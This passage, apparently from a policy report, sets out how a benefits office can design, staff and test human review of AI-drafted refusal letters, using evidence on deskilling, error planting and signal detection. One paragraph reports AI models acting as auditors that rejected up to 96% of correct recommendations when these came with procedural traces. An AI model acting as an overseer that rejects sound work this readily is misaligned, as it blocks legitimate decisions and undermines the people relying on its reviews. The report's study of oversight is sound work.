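The draft refusal fills most of the benefits office's current screen, and a link at the top opens the file in another window. The screen also has a large green "Approve" button, a small grey "Return" button that opens a form, and a counter showing that 37 letters are waiting. The AI system's reasoning, that the income of 2,460 exceeds the limit of 2,300, appears beside the letter. A reviewer checks 2,460 against the March payslip, finds it there and approves.

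The new screen does not show the letter at first, and it no longer has the counter. The times below are assumptions based on the 20 minutes the full check already takes.

| Step | What the screen shows | What the reviewer does | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The application, the payslips and the list of exceptions | Looks for anything that could change the outcome; notes the income, the household and the source of each | 9 |
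| 2 | The income limits and the appeal rules | Confirms the limit and the deadline; notes the expected outcome | 4 |
| 3 | The draft, with the supporting passage beside each claim, differences from the notes marked, and unused documents listed | Settles each difference from the record | 5 |
| 4 | Two questions from the error log, the certificate, and "Approve" and "Return" buttons of equal size | Answers, names the records used and chooses | 2 |

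In step 1, the reviewer adds up the payslips, sees the back pay and records an income of 2,160. When the draft appears, a simple program flags that it gives a different income, without indicating which figure is right. The reviewer reopens the payslip, checks the rule on back pay and returns the letter.

Another reviewer might miss the back pay and write down 2,460. Their note would then match the draft, and they would be more confident in the wrong figure than before. The question about one-off payments in step 4 gives them another chance to catch the mistake, if the office has seen it before and logged it. Otherwise the letter will probably go out with the error.

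The notes add two minutes to the old check, and the passages beside the text save two, though the saving is less certain. Without it, each full check takes 22 minutes, and checking the planned 5,000 letters in full takes about 170 more hours a month. The 25 reviewers would then be busy 91% of the time instead of 85%. Step 1 has the best evidence of any part of the design, so it would be better to drop the questions in step 4 or hire another reviewer than to drop step 1.

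The office should test the new screen on a random sample of its letters while reviewers check the rest on the old one. The Colorado trial shows why both screens have to be tested at the same time. Officials rated the AI system highly, and its questions were much better than those in the historical record. Only the comparison with colleagues working without it showed that it had not improved the officials' work.

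## Training reviewers and keeping their skill

The redesigned review screen helps only if reviewers know the rules well enough to work out a family's income from the payslips. Several of the rules compared earlier require training, but none describes what a trained reviewer must be able to do, so an office could comply by recording that its staff attended a course.

A trained reviewer of AI drafts should know the subject well enough to write the letter from the file without AI. They should also know the mistakes the tool tends to make, such as taking the income from the latest payslip or leaving out exceptions that the caseworker's request didn't mention. The office's error log is the best material for teaching these mistakes, and reviewers need a fresh briefing whenever the supplier changes the model. Finally, reviewers should have shown that they can find errors in real files with the AI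 switched off. This last requirement matters most, because an office can teach the other two without anyone learning them. A warning about automation bias meets none of these requirements, since training has not prevented the bias.

An office can lose these skills in three ways. Experienced people stop practising, newcomers never learn because they no longer write letters, which is how people used to learn, and managers stop paying for skill because the tool works.

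### Experienced people who stop practising

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen. They compared procedures that doctors did without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). The fall was 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5.

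Nobody assigned patients or doctors at random, so the patients, the season or the doctors' effort may have changed too. When the doctors used AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, according to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors. That is below their earlier rate without AI, although randomised trials have found that such tools raise detection. This suggests that the later patients had fewer adenomas to find, or that the doctors used AI for different patients. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

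A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before they had the AI and in 27.2% after it was taken away, a difference that chance could easily explain. The result is precise enough to make a lasting fall as large as the Polish one unlikely, although the two studies counted different things. Individual doctors varied a good deal, and six of the 13 found fewer polyps at the end than at the start.

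Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish doctors were using AI on some patients in the same months that they worked without it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Skill might therefore dip while people work with a tool and recover after they stop. That recovery would not help the benefits office much, because its reviewers will see AI drafts every day, which puts them closer to the position of the Polish doctors.

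The closest case to office work is an accounting firm in Northern Europe. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, interviewed staff who had used software for seven years to calculate how fixed assets, such as machinery, lose value. The calculation is hard because the company accounts and the tax return follow different rules, and small differences can build up over years. When the firm dropped the software to simplify its IT systems, experienced accountants found they had forgotten how to do the work. They relearned it by doing it, laboriously checking the tax figures by hand in a spreadsheet.

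One accountant admitted to looking at the software's results only roughly and mostly trusting that they were right. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe a loop in which reliance makes people complacent, they pay less attention to the task, and their skill declines without workers or managers noticing. The accountants still produced tax reports while the software ran, so no one had reason to ask whether they could do so without it. The study covers one firm and relies on what people said about their own skills, which nobody had tested beforehand.

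People can also be poor judges of their own skill. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, describes a 2010 test in which the Flight Safety Foundation had 30 experienced American airline pilots fly by hand with basic instruments. On a five-point scale on which 4 met the official standard, their average scores ranged from 2.4 for holding patterns to 3.2 for take-offs. Yet 80% had said they usually flew by hand below 10,000 feet. An office should therefore not rely on its reviewers' own sense of whether they can still work without AI.

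*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) reviews research on how skills fade without use. Unused skills fade faster in tasks that depend on thinking and accuracy, such as checking letters, than in physical ones. In simulator tests of 126 randomly chosen airline pilots, recent practice was a better predictor of how well they flew by hand than total experience. A reviewer with 20 years of service may therefore be rusty without recent practice.

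None of these studies followed civil servants over time. Gan and Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University and a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, conclude that researchers still need to measure how people's ability to detect errors in a particular task changes over the long run. An office that tests its reviewers regularly would have better evidence about its own staff than these studies can provide.

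### Newcomers who learned by drafting

A junior caseworker used to learn the rules by writing refusal letters and having a colleague correct them. If an AI system writes the letters, the junior produces finished work from the first week but may never learn what an applicant's payslips have to show, and the office won't notice the gap until it needs a new reviewer.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how using AI affects what programmers learn. They gave 52 people who were new to a code library up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. Half could use an AI assistant that was able to write the full solution. On a quiz about the library, taken afterward without AI, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks. The gap was largest on questions about finding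 and diagnosing faults in code, the skill a reviewer most needs. Shen and Tamkin attribute the other group's advantage to having run into more errors and fixed them without help.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal:

| How participants used the AI | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% |
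| Asked it repeatedly to fix or verify their code | 4 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 86% |

The groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked good questions might have learned more anyway. The experiment lasted about an hour and tested people straight afterwards. It shows how AI help can interfere with learning something new, but not what happens to a caseworker over three years.

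The evidence that AI help can build skill is weaker than the evidence that it can leave skill unharmed. The people who asked about concepts took no longer than those without AI, but scored only about as well. In the Norwegian trial, the seven inexperienced doctors found polyps in 31.9% of patients before they had the AI, 39.5% while they used it and 36.3% afterwards. The gain that remained afterwards disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between the doctors. Three of the seven did 25 procedures or fewer in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes the same pattern across controlled experiments. AI help often improves the work at hand while later unaided ability stays flat or falls, and the outcome varies a lot with the design of the help.

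A newcomer in the benefits office should therefore write the letter first. They could then ask the AI system which facts in the file the letter leaves out, and look up each one. They could also ask it to explain how the hardship payment works and compare the answer with the official rules, since the caseworkers in Los Angeles often followed wrong suggestions from a chatbot. Both exercises give the trainee more to think about without the AI doing the job for them.

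The same paper on skill formation notes that records of AI use at work reveal the use of existing skills far more readily than the learning of new ones. A manager's dashboard has the same limitation. It will show that a junior caseworker completes as many letters as a colleague with ten years' experience, and the manager may take this as a sign that the training is going well.

### Managers who stop paying for skill

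Between 2012 and early 2016, the Canadian government cut about 1,200 pay adviser posts in 46 departments and agencies. It replaced them with 460 advisers and 90 support staff at one centre in New Brunswick, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada (2017). Pay advisers had corrected mistakes and processed changes such as parental leave and overtime. In the same period, the government was introducing a new pay system called Phoenix.

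The Office of the Auditor General of Canada (2018) found that about 30% of employees paid through the Phoenix pay system had errors in a payslip from April 2016, and 51% had errors in one from April 2017. By June 2017, more than 494,500 pay requests were outstanding. The government had expected to save $70 million a year but instead faced about $2.2 billion in unplanned spending, according to the Standing Senate Committee on National Finance. More than 233,000 transactions were still waiting in September 2025, according to GPA's *Phoenix backlog must be cleared to avoid old errors infecting new system* (2026).

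Phoenix was a faulty system, so the loss of skilled staff was not the only cause of its failures. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, an official named cuts to testing, training and the system's functions as causes, alongside the elimination of 700 posts and the "loss of critical capacity and expertise". Still, the government gave up experienced staff before it knew whether the system worked, which left fewer people able to correct the errors.

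Gan and Gan show that something similar can happen when the tool works very well and managers act sensibly. In their model, an organisation has people and an automated checking tool looking for the same kind of error. The evidence from three sources adds up: what a person without special training would notice, the skill of trained people (S) and the tool (T). In their worked illustration, with false alarms held at 5%, the share of errors found is:

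detection = Φ(√(0.25 + S + T) − 1.645)

Here 0.25 is what an untrained person contributes, and Φ uses the bell curve to convert a number into a percentage, so Φ(0) is 50%. With a weak tool, T is 2.25 and the organisation keeps a skill level of 5.12. The three terms add up to 7.62, the square root of which is 2.76, and detection is Φ(1.115), or 86.8%. If the tool stops working, T drops to zero and detection falls to 75.0%.

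Skill fades by 15% in each period unless staff practise or train, and both cost money. The organisation chooses the amount that gives the lowest total of these costs and the harm from missed errors. Gan and Gan then compare three tools:

| Tool | Share of routine work kept for practice | Skill (S) | Detection while the tool works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
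| Weak (T = 2.25) | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middling (T = 6.25) | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong (T = 16) | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the strong tool buys much less training because training costs the same in both organisations, but skill adds little while the tool works. By the formula, one more unit of skill would raise detection by about 3.4 percentage points in the weak-tool organisation and by only 0.2 in the strong-tool organisation. The strong-tool organisation gives up practice first and keeps a little cheap training, which plausibly describes many training budgets. When the tool fails, its staff miss 78.5% of errors, while people with no special training would miss 87.4%.

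In the model, everyone is careful and expects the loss of skill. Averaged over good and bad periods, the organisation with the strong tool misses 8.8% of errors and the one with the weak tool misses 15.0%, so the strong tool is still the better choice. The gap after a failure also closes fairly quickly, because the organisation starts rebuilding skill at once. These are good arguments against keeping skill for its own sake. But during interruptions the strong-tool organisation misses 41.3% of errors, compared with 23.0% for the weak-tool one, and the lower average doesn't help the people who get wrong letters in those months.

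A public office may also keep too little skill because others bear the harm from its mistakes. When Gan and Gan let the organisation with the middling tool bear only 30% of the harm, it cut its skill from 2.46 to 0.57, and its detection at the start of a failure fell from 50% to 23%. Similarly, a benefits office loses nothing when it wrongly refuses a household that doesn't appeal. The strongest reason for a fixed practice minimum is that an office weighing only its own expenses and losses will choose too little practice.

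Gan and Gan chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism and did not estimate them from data. The result also depends on skill and the tool being substitutes. If reviewers need skill to make sense of what the tool reports, a better tool could make skilled people more valuable. In the model, skill and the tool are substitutes whenever the tool finds at least half of the errors without a trained person.

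The model applies more directly to the benefits office's checking software than to its drafting system. If the drafting system breaks down, no AI drafts arrive and staff write letters by hand. It is more dangerous if the software that compares the letter with the file stops working properly while drafts keep coming, perhaps because somebody loaded last year's income limits. Gan and Gan's calculation starts once people recognise the failure, and in an office only somebody who knows the limits without looking at the software is likely to recognise it.

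### How much skill to hold in reserve

Retraining people after the tool fails takes time, and letters keep going out in the meantime. Gan and Gan calculate how much skill an organisation needs at the start to get through that period.

Suppose the office needs a skill level of 1, loses 10% of its skill each period, and any new training takes four periods to count. If it starts with exactly 1, it has 0.9 after one period, 0.81 after two and 0.729 after three, so it falls short in each of them. In the fourth period the new training arrives. The starting level therefore has to survive three losses and still be 1:

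starting level × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 1, so starting level = 1 ÷ 0.729 = 1.372

In general, the office finds the starting level it needs by dividing the level it must maintain by the share of skill that survives each period, once for every period before new training takes effect except the last. The reserve can be smaller if trainees who started earlier add capacity in the meantime. If they add 0.1 in every period, they exactly offset the loss, and a starting level of 1 is enough. The reserve can also be smaller if checking by hand during the failure restores people's skill, as seems to have happened in the accounting firm.

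The factor of 1.372 multiplies the skill level in the formula, not the share of errors found. In the illustration, reviewers need a skill level of 2.46 to find 50% of errors without the tool. Multiplying that by 1.372 gives 3.37, which corresponds to finding about 60%. To stay at or above 50% while it retrains people, an office would therefore need reviewers who find about 60% on the day the tool fails.

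The same calculation applies to the number of qualified reviewers. If 3% of them leave each quarter and a new one takes four quarters to qualify, the office should divide the number it needs by 0.97 three times, which adds nearly 10%. Instead of keeping this margin, it can have people already in training, but it can't rely on advertising the jobs when somebody resigns.

An office that can safely stop sending letters until the tool works again needs little or no reserve. It can also tell reviewers to return letters on weaker suspicion. In the illustration, allowing false alarms to rise from 5% to 20% raises the strong-tool organisation's detection at the start of a failure from 21.5% to 50.6%. But either response delays letters, so households waiting for a benefit decision would wait longer.

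### What reactor operators and pilots have to do

Some regulators already require recent practice. According to Gan and Gan, an American nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before working independently again. Every operator also takes an operating test each year and practises specified emergencies, on a simulator where necessary. To fly passengers, an airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the previous 90 days.

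The pilots' rule counts landings whether or not they are flown by hand. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, encouraged airlines to give pilots more opportunities to fly manually. The Inspector General's auditors later visited nine airlines and found that the FAA could not tell how often pilots flew manually or whether its advice had changed anything. FAA officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time, but no industry-wide analysis supported the figure.

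Only two of the nine airlines had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. Two airlines discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. One of them allowed it only in "low-threat" environments, and its managers said their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in those. A pilot who examined others for the FAA told the auditors that most people "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" in tests, to avoid mistakes. The audit is ten years old, and since 2019 a 2013 rule has required airlines to include more manual manoeuvres in simulator training. But an office that reviews AI drafts could easily copy all three ways of avoiding practice.

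If a benefits office only encourages its staff to write some letters without AI, reviewers with a queue of letters will probably put it off. The office should require a set number of letters written with the AI off and have its document system count them. It should also switch the AI off during tests, because telling people not to use it is not enough. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after stricter warnings. The researchers got a reliable comparison only after they changed the platform they recruited from and watched screen recordings.

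### A practice minimum for the benefits office

The clause below adapts the reactor rules to letters. Its figures are starting points, because no study shows how many letters it takes to maintain a reviewer's skill.

1. To qualify, a reviewer has written 100 letters of this type without AI, has studied the current error log, and has passed a test on unfamiliar files with the AI off.
2. Each quarter, every reviewer writes 24 letters from the file alone. At least six are of a difficult kind, such as those to self-employed applicants. Only letters for which the system has recorded that the AI was off count.
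3. Every six months, each reviewer repeats the test. Missed errors, missed omissions and false alarms all count.
4. A reviewer who falls below the minimum or fails the test stops approving letters alone. They return after 20 full checks that a qualified colleague repeats.
5. Managers may not waive the minimum because of a backlog. The office reports each quarter how many reviewers met it.
6. New caseworkers write their first 100 letters without AI.

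Twenty-four letters take about 18 hours a quarter, far less than a reactor operator's 56 hours. The office can ask for less because its redesigned screen already makes reviewers work from the file alone for 13 of the 22 minutes each check takes. If the office keeps the old screen, which shows the draft first, it should set a higher minimum.

Exercises can replace some of the letters. Gan and Gan cite a review of medical training in which simulation with deliberate practice worked better than traditional clinical training for specific skills. Reviewers could practise on old files with known errors and get immediate feedback, which a real letter often doesn't give. But the exercises must contain surprises, because if every one contains a wrong income, reviewers will learn to look for wrong incomes. A NASA study that the Inspector General cites found that pilots' responses to emergencies they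 had practised in scripted training might not carry over well to real flights.

In staff time, the practice minimum would cost the benefits office:

| Item | Hours a month for 25 reviewers |
|---|---|
| Writing eight letters each, at 45 minutes a letter | 150 |
| Reading colleagues' corrections, half an hour each | 12.5 |
| Test with the AI off, three hours every six months | 12.5 |
| Total | 175 |

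This is 6.4% of the team's 2,750 checking hours a month, or the work of about 1.6 people. It leaves out the time to prepare the tests and the 17 hours caseworkers save by not preparing AI requests for those 200 letters. A colleague would have checked the letters anyway, so the plan already includes the time for that.

The team doesn't have enough time for the practice minimum. With the new screen, reviewers are already busy 91% of the time. The practice would raise this to 97%, and letters would wait much longer. Two more reviewers would bring it back to about 90%, and the reserve calculation also calls for two more. The office needs the equivalent of 24.2 reviewers to handle the work and the practice. If 3% leave each quarter and replacements take a year to qualify, it should start with 26.5, or 27 people. By the last quarter the remaining reviewers would have no slack, so an office with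 high turnover should hire more or train people continuously.

The two extra salaries pay for practice that should reduce the number of errors reviewers miss when the software fails. The office gives a full check to 5,000 letters a month, and if 5% contain an error, there are 250 to find. If reviewers find 80% of these with the software but only 50% without it, they will miss 75 more errors a month when it fails, in letters that mostly refuse or cut a benefit. If practice had kept their unaided detection at 70%, they would miss 25 more. Managers will be tempted to cut the practice because it may make little visible difference in months when the software works.

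Training newcomers takes less time than it appears. Writing a letter without AI takes 40 minutes longer than preparing an AI request, so the 100 letters required to qualify as a reviewer take about 67 extra hours per person, and more at a beginner's pace. A team of 27 that loses 3% each quarter needs about three new reviewers a year. If only half of new caseworkers become reviewers, the office has to train six a year, which takes about 400 extra hours. It should train them this way even in a year when no reviewer leaves, because caseworkers who have only prepared AI requests would still have to write the 100 letters before qualifying.

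## Testing whether reviewers catch errors

Suppose an auditor asks the benefits office to show that its reviewers stop incorrect letters. The office can produce thousands of approvals, full training records and a certificate for every letter, but these would look much the same if reviewers approved letters without opening the file. As Gan and Gan point out, counting course hours or requiring clicks does not show that anyone has gained the skill.

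The share of drafts that reviewers return depends on the drafts as well as the reviewers. If 5% of drafts contain an error and reviewers find 80% of those, they return 4% of all drafts. If 20% contain an error and reviewers find only 20% of those, they also return 4%. The share may fall because the supplier has improved the model or because reviewers have stopped reading the drafts.

Counting edits has the same weakness. In hospitals that tried AI-drafted replies to patients, clinicians had to edit nearly all the drafts they used, and researchers often measured how much text the clinicians changed, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*. But a reviewer can rewrite the first paragraph of a refusal letter and leave the wrong income figure in the second.

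An office should still keep an override log that lists each time a reviewer rejected or changed what the AI system wrote. In *Human review*, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, tells organisations to log these cases with the reasons, which show which mistakes recur. The log becomes much more useful if a colleague who neither drafted nor reviewed the letter spends five minutes on each entry, deciding from the record whether the draft was really wrong. The office then knows how many overrides were justified. It still doesn't know how many errors nobody noticed, which it can find out by planting errors in drafts or by rechecking signed letters.

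### Planting errors

The test that comes closest so far to the work of a letter office involved doctors. Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Between 13 and 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal adequately with the errors, according to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service. The study was a small simulation, but counting approvals or edits would not have revealed the problem.

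An office can run a similar test inside its ordinary work:

1. Choose the error types from the override log, such as a figure from the wrong payslip, a rule that doesn't fit the household, a wrong deadline and a missing exception. The test measures only the types it contains, so it must include omissions.
2. Have a colleague outside the review team check each chosen draft against the file until they are sure it is right. Otherwise a reviewer who spots a genuine mistake will look as if they raised a false alarm.
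3. Plant one error in a copy of the draft, and leave other verified drafts as they are.
4. Put the copy in the normal queue. The document system marks it as a test, hides the mark from the reviewer and refuses to send it. The household gets the verified version straight away.
5. Count a find only if the reviewer names the planted error. Count a false alarm when a reviewer returns a draft that was right.
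6. Tell the reviewer the result the same day and show them the record.

In step 3, it is better to introduce errors by changing the AI system's input than by editing its draft. If the office removes a medical certificate from the input, or supplies last year's income limit, the system will produce the error in its usual fluent prose. If someone types a wrong figure into a finished letter, another sentence may still match the correct figure and reveal the test.

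A test of reviewers should count false alarms, because a reviewer who returned every document would catch every planted error. In *How Procedural Traces Shift the Decision Criterion of LLM Overseers* (2026), Chen, Zheng and colleagues had five AI models audit recommendations, some with planted errors. The models caught between 99.3% and 100% of the errors. But the model with the most false alarms rejected 58% of the correct recommendations, and 96% when each came with a detailed account of how somebody had supposedly checked it.

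### Separating skill from suspicion

Signal detection theory, the statistics of telling a real signal from noise, offers a way to combine the two counts. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies it to people who monitor AI systems and have to decide when the evidence of a problem is strong enough to step in. The sensitivity index, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

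The hit rate is the share of faulty drafts that a reviewer catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct drafts that the reviewer returns. The measure d′ is z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. Since z is 0 for 50% and −1.645 for 5%, a team that catches 50% of faulty drafts and returns 5% of correct ones has a d′ of 0 − (−1.645) = 1.645. A reviewer who returns drafts at random has equal rates and a d′ of 0.

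A team that catches 79% of errors but returns 20% of correct drafts also has a d′ of 1.645. It distinguishes correct letters from faulty ones as well as the first team does, but returns drafts on weaker suspicion. Among 1,000 letters of which 50 are faulty, the first team would catch 25 errors and return about 48 correct letters, while the second would catch about 40 errors and return 190 correct letters. An instruction from managers can change how readily a team returns drafts, but raising d′ takes more time per letter, better training or a better screen.

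Small tests give imprecise results. With 100 faulty and 100 clean drafts, d′ has a standard error of about 0.25 in this example, by Gan and Gan's calculation. The true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.15 to 2.14, which means that at 5% false alarms the team might catch anywhere from 31% to 69% of errors. Most of the uncertainty comes from the clean drafts, because a 5% rate among 100 drafts rests on five events. With 400 clean drafts, the standard error falls to 0.16. An office that rules on every returned draft can measure false alarms with little extra work, since its ordinary letters supply thousands of clean cases.

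The office can also test the same people on similar drafts with the checking software switched on and off. In Gan and Gan's illustration, reviewers caught 50% of errors without the software and 91.1% with a middling tool, and their d′ rose from 1.645 to 2.993. The squares of these d′ values are 2.71 and 8.96. The 2.71 is almost all the reviewers' own skill, and the difference of 6.25 is the software's contribution.

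Running the software alone on the same drafts shows how much it could have contributed. If the software's squared d′ is 6.25 but the reviewers using it catch only 80% of errors, their squared d′ is about 6.2, and the software has added only 3.5. Reviewers may be deferring to the software where they should trust themselves, or it may be finding errors they would have found anyway. The comparison is less exact when the software gives only a pass or fail, which carries less information than a score.

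Repeating the software's own test on current letters is also worthwhile because, if somebody has loaded the wrong income limits, the software's d′ will fall before anyone reports a fault.

### What airports have learned

Airports have planted fake threats in government-regulated security checks for years. In threat image projection, the X-ray system occasionally adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the picture of a passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if they suspect something and learns at once whether the threat was a projection. They then examine the bag again without the projected image. Letter reviewers also need to recheck the letter after finding a planted error, since they may assume that the rest is fine.

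In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system added a threat image to 2.9% of bags. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of those items. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on projected threats had about 1.5 times the odds of finding a real one.

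However, screeners found projected threats more often than real ones. Some projections look artificial. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), 83 screeners searched 600 images with projected threats. About one image in six contained a visible flaw, such as a bomb lying at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. The badly aligned threats were easier to find, but the effect was small. Without them, the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%.

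Familiarity with the test items may matter more. The average hit rate in Buser and colleagues' data rose over the four years and eventually passed 90%. The screeners may have improved or come to know the images. Either way, the test became worse at distinguishing good screeners from weak ones, and Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easy images when the average approaches 90%. An office that plants the same missing hardship payment every month will have this problem much sooner.

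The airport data also show how many tests it takes to judge one person. Reliability is the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them rather than luck. When the images were hard enough, a screener needed about 100 projections in half a year to reach a reliability of 0.7, which is good enough for comparing groups. For decisions with consequences for the individual, such as compulsory retraining, the usual recommendation is at least 0.8, which took 214 projections on average. Reaching 0.9 took 481. The system recorded no usable false-alarm rate, so these scores can't distinguish screeners who are better at spotting threats from those who flag more images.

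### Rare errors are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, report that the miss rate in a laboratory version of baggage screening roughly quadrupled when the share of bags with a threat was cut from 50% to 1%. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found the same effect in 125 newly trained screeners. Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021), in *When experience does not promote expertise*, found that professional identity-card checkers, like novices, accepted a larger share of fakes when fakes were rare, and that years of experience made no difference.

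These experiments all used images, and nobody seems to have repeated them with letters. If the effect carries over, reviewers may miss a larger share of the remaining errors as AI drafts improve and errors become rarer. A test session in which half the letters are faulty would also overstate the share of errors that reviewers normally catch. Such sessions are efficient for comparing performance with and without software, but measuring performance in everyday work requires planting errors at a low rate in the normal queue.

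Planting many errors to keep reviewers alert can also make them raise more false alarms. Chen and Howe had students search for mock tumours and added known targets until 44% of the images contained one. In the more realistic of their two experiments, the students found more of the real targets but raised more false alarms, and their d′ stayed about the same. Wolfe and colleagues had better results with short bursts of frequent targets and immediate feedback, which helped new airport screeners. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, an earlier laboratory study tried seven remedies and only the bursts worked, though they also raised false alarms. Planted errors are safest when used to measure how well reviewers catch errors. A practice session with many errors before a shift is worth trying, provided the office tracks how many correct letters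 reviewers send back afterwards.

### Checking signed letters again

Re-review can find mistakes that nobody thought to plant. A second reviewer checks a random sample of signed letters without seeing the first reviewer's notes or certificate, and a third person settles disagreements. The office does this in addition to reviewing every letter, not as a substitute, to measure the errors the first review missed.

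The largest example in American welfare is the quality control system for SNAP, the federal food assistance programme. Every month, state reviewers draw a sample of cases and recalculate each household's entitlement, and federal staff re-check part of the sample. An error can be a payment to an ineligible household, a wrong amount or a misapplied rule, according to Ballotpedia. USDA, which runs the programme, announced a national payment error rate of 10.62%, or $10.1 billion, for fiscal year 2025 (USDA, 2026). The rate counts both overpayments and underpayments, including underpayments to families who never complained.

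Congress will require states with an error rate of 6% or more to pay 5%, 10% or 15% of the cost of benefits, in most cases from October 2027, and to submit a plan that addresses the root causes of their errors. Requiring a plan is a sensible use of a sample, but requiring payment is riskier because the rates are complex, sensitive and can fluctuate significantly, as APHSA (2026), the association of state human services agencies, warned. The problem would be worse for a small office. If re-reviewers find errors in 6% of 300 letters, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 9%, so whether the office faced a penalty that starts at 6% would depend largely on luck.

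Checking can also get worse when managers have to defend the resulting score. For nearly 15 years, the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes over American veterans' benefits, had lawyers review a random 5 to 10% of its judges' draft decisions. When the lawyers found a legal error, they wrote the judge a memo so that the judge could correct the draft before it went out. Because the selection was random, Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, could compare the later outcomes of reviewed and unreviewed decisions, using records of nearly 600,000 cases.

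The review made no appreciable difference to how often veterans appealed or how often the court overturned the Board. Ho and colleagues think the programme could hardly have worked, because it also produced the accuracy figure that the Board reported to Congress, and every error the lawyers recorded lowered that figure. The Board was still advertising 94% accuracy when the study came out, according to Medical Xpress (2019). In the same article, David Ames, a co-author who had run the review office, said that talented lawyers had spent their time on "an essentially arbitrary number that glossed over quality problems".

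*Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, a companion paper, found similar confusion at three agencies about the purpose of quality assurance. An office can avoid some of this confusion by having re-reviewers report to someone other than the head of the review team, and by never using their error count as its main performance measure. The office also has to act on what the re-reviewers find. The Board now checks a random sample of drafts every month and tracks how its decisions fare in court, but GAO found that it had not fully assessed the causes of its common errors.

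### Staff objections, and what to do with the results

Reviewers may reasonably see a planted error as a trap and resent it. Most of that resentment probably comes from secrecy about the programme, which the test doesn't need. The airport screeners knew the system was monitoring them with false threats. Chen and Howe told their participants about the added targets because they didn't think a hospital could deceive its radiologists. An office can announce that it plants errors, say roughly how many and what kinds, and keep secret only which letters contain them. Letters with planted errors should count towards the daily workload limit like any others.

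The UK regulator also suggests "mystery shopping", in which a reviewer who disagrees with the AI system receives deliberately misleading information. A small office should probably leave this out, because it puts pressure on reviewers just when they are doing what the office most wants, and colleagues will hear about it.

Staff also object that luck will decide who gets blamed, and they are right. Under the benefits office's practice minimum, each reviewer takes a three-hour test every six months and needs extra supervision after failing it. At 22 minutes a letter, a reviewer can check eight letters in that time. If five of them are faulty, a reviewer who normally catches 80% of errors will miss two or more about a quarter of the time. The office should therefore fail someone only for a very poor result, or after a second test confirms the first.

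The EU prescribes extra training for airport screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports also reward or penalise staff for their scores. Bonuses would be a mistake in a letter office because they would reward people for looking for planted errors rather than real ones. Individual results are best used as feedback. The office should use team results to examine working conditions first. If reviewers miss most omissions, for instance, it should check how long they get with the file before it considers who is doing the reviewing.

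### A year of tests in a small office

A small office with six reviewers gives 1,350 letters a month a full check. It could spread its tests over a year like this:

| When | What | Hours in the year |
|---|---|---|
| January and February | Choose error types and targets, agree the rules with staff, announce the programme | 20 |
| Every month | Decide whether each returned draft was really wrong, about 67 a month at five minutes | 67 |
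| March to December | Plant ten errors a month: 40 wrong figures or dates, 20 wrong rules and 40 omissions in all | 87 |
| Every month | Re-review 25 approved letters | 110 |
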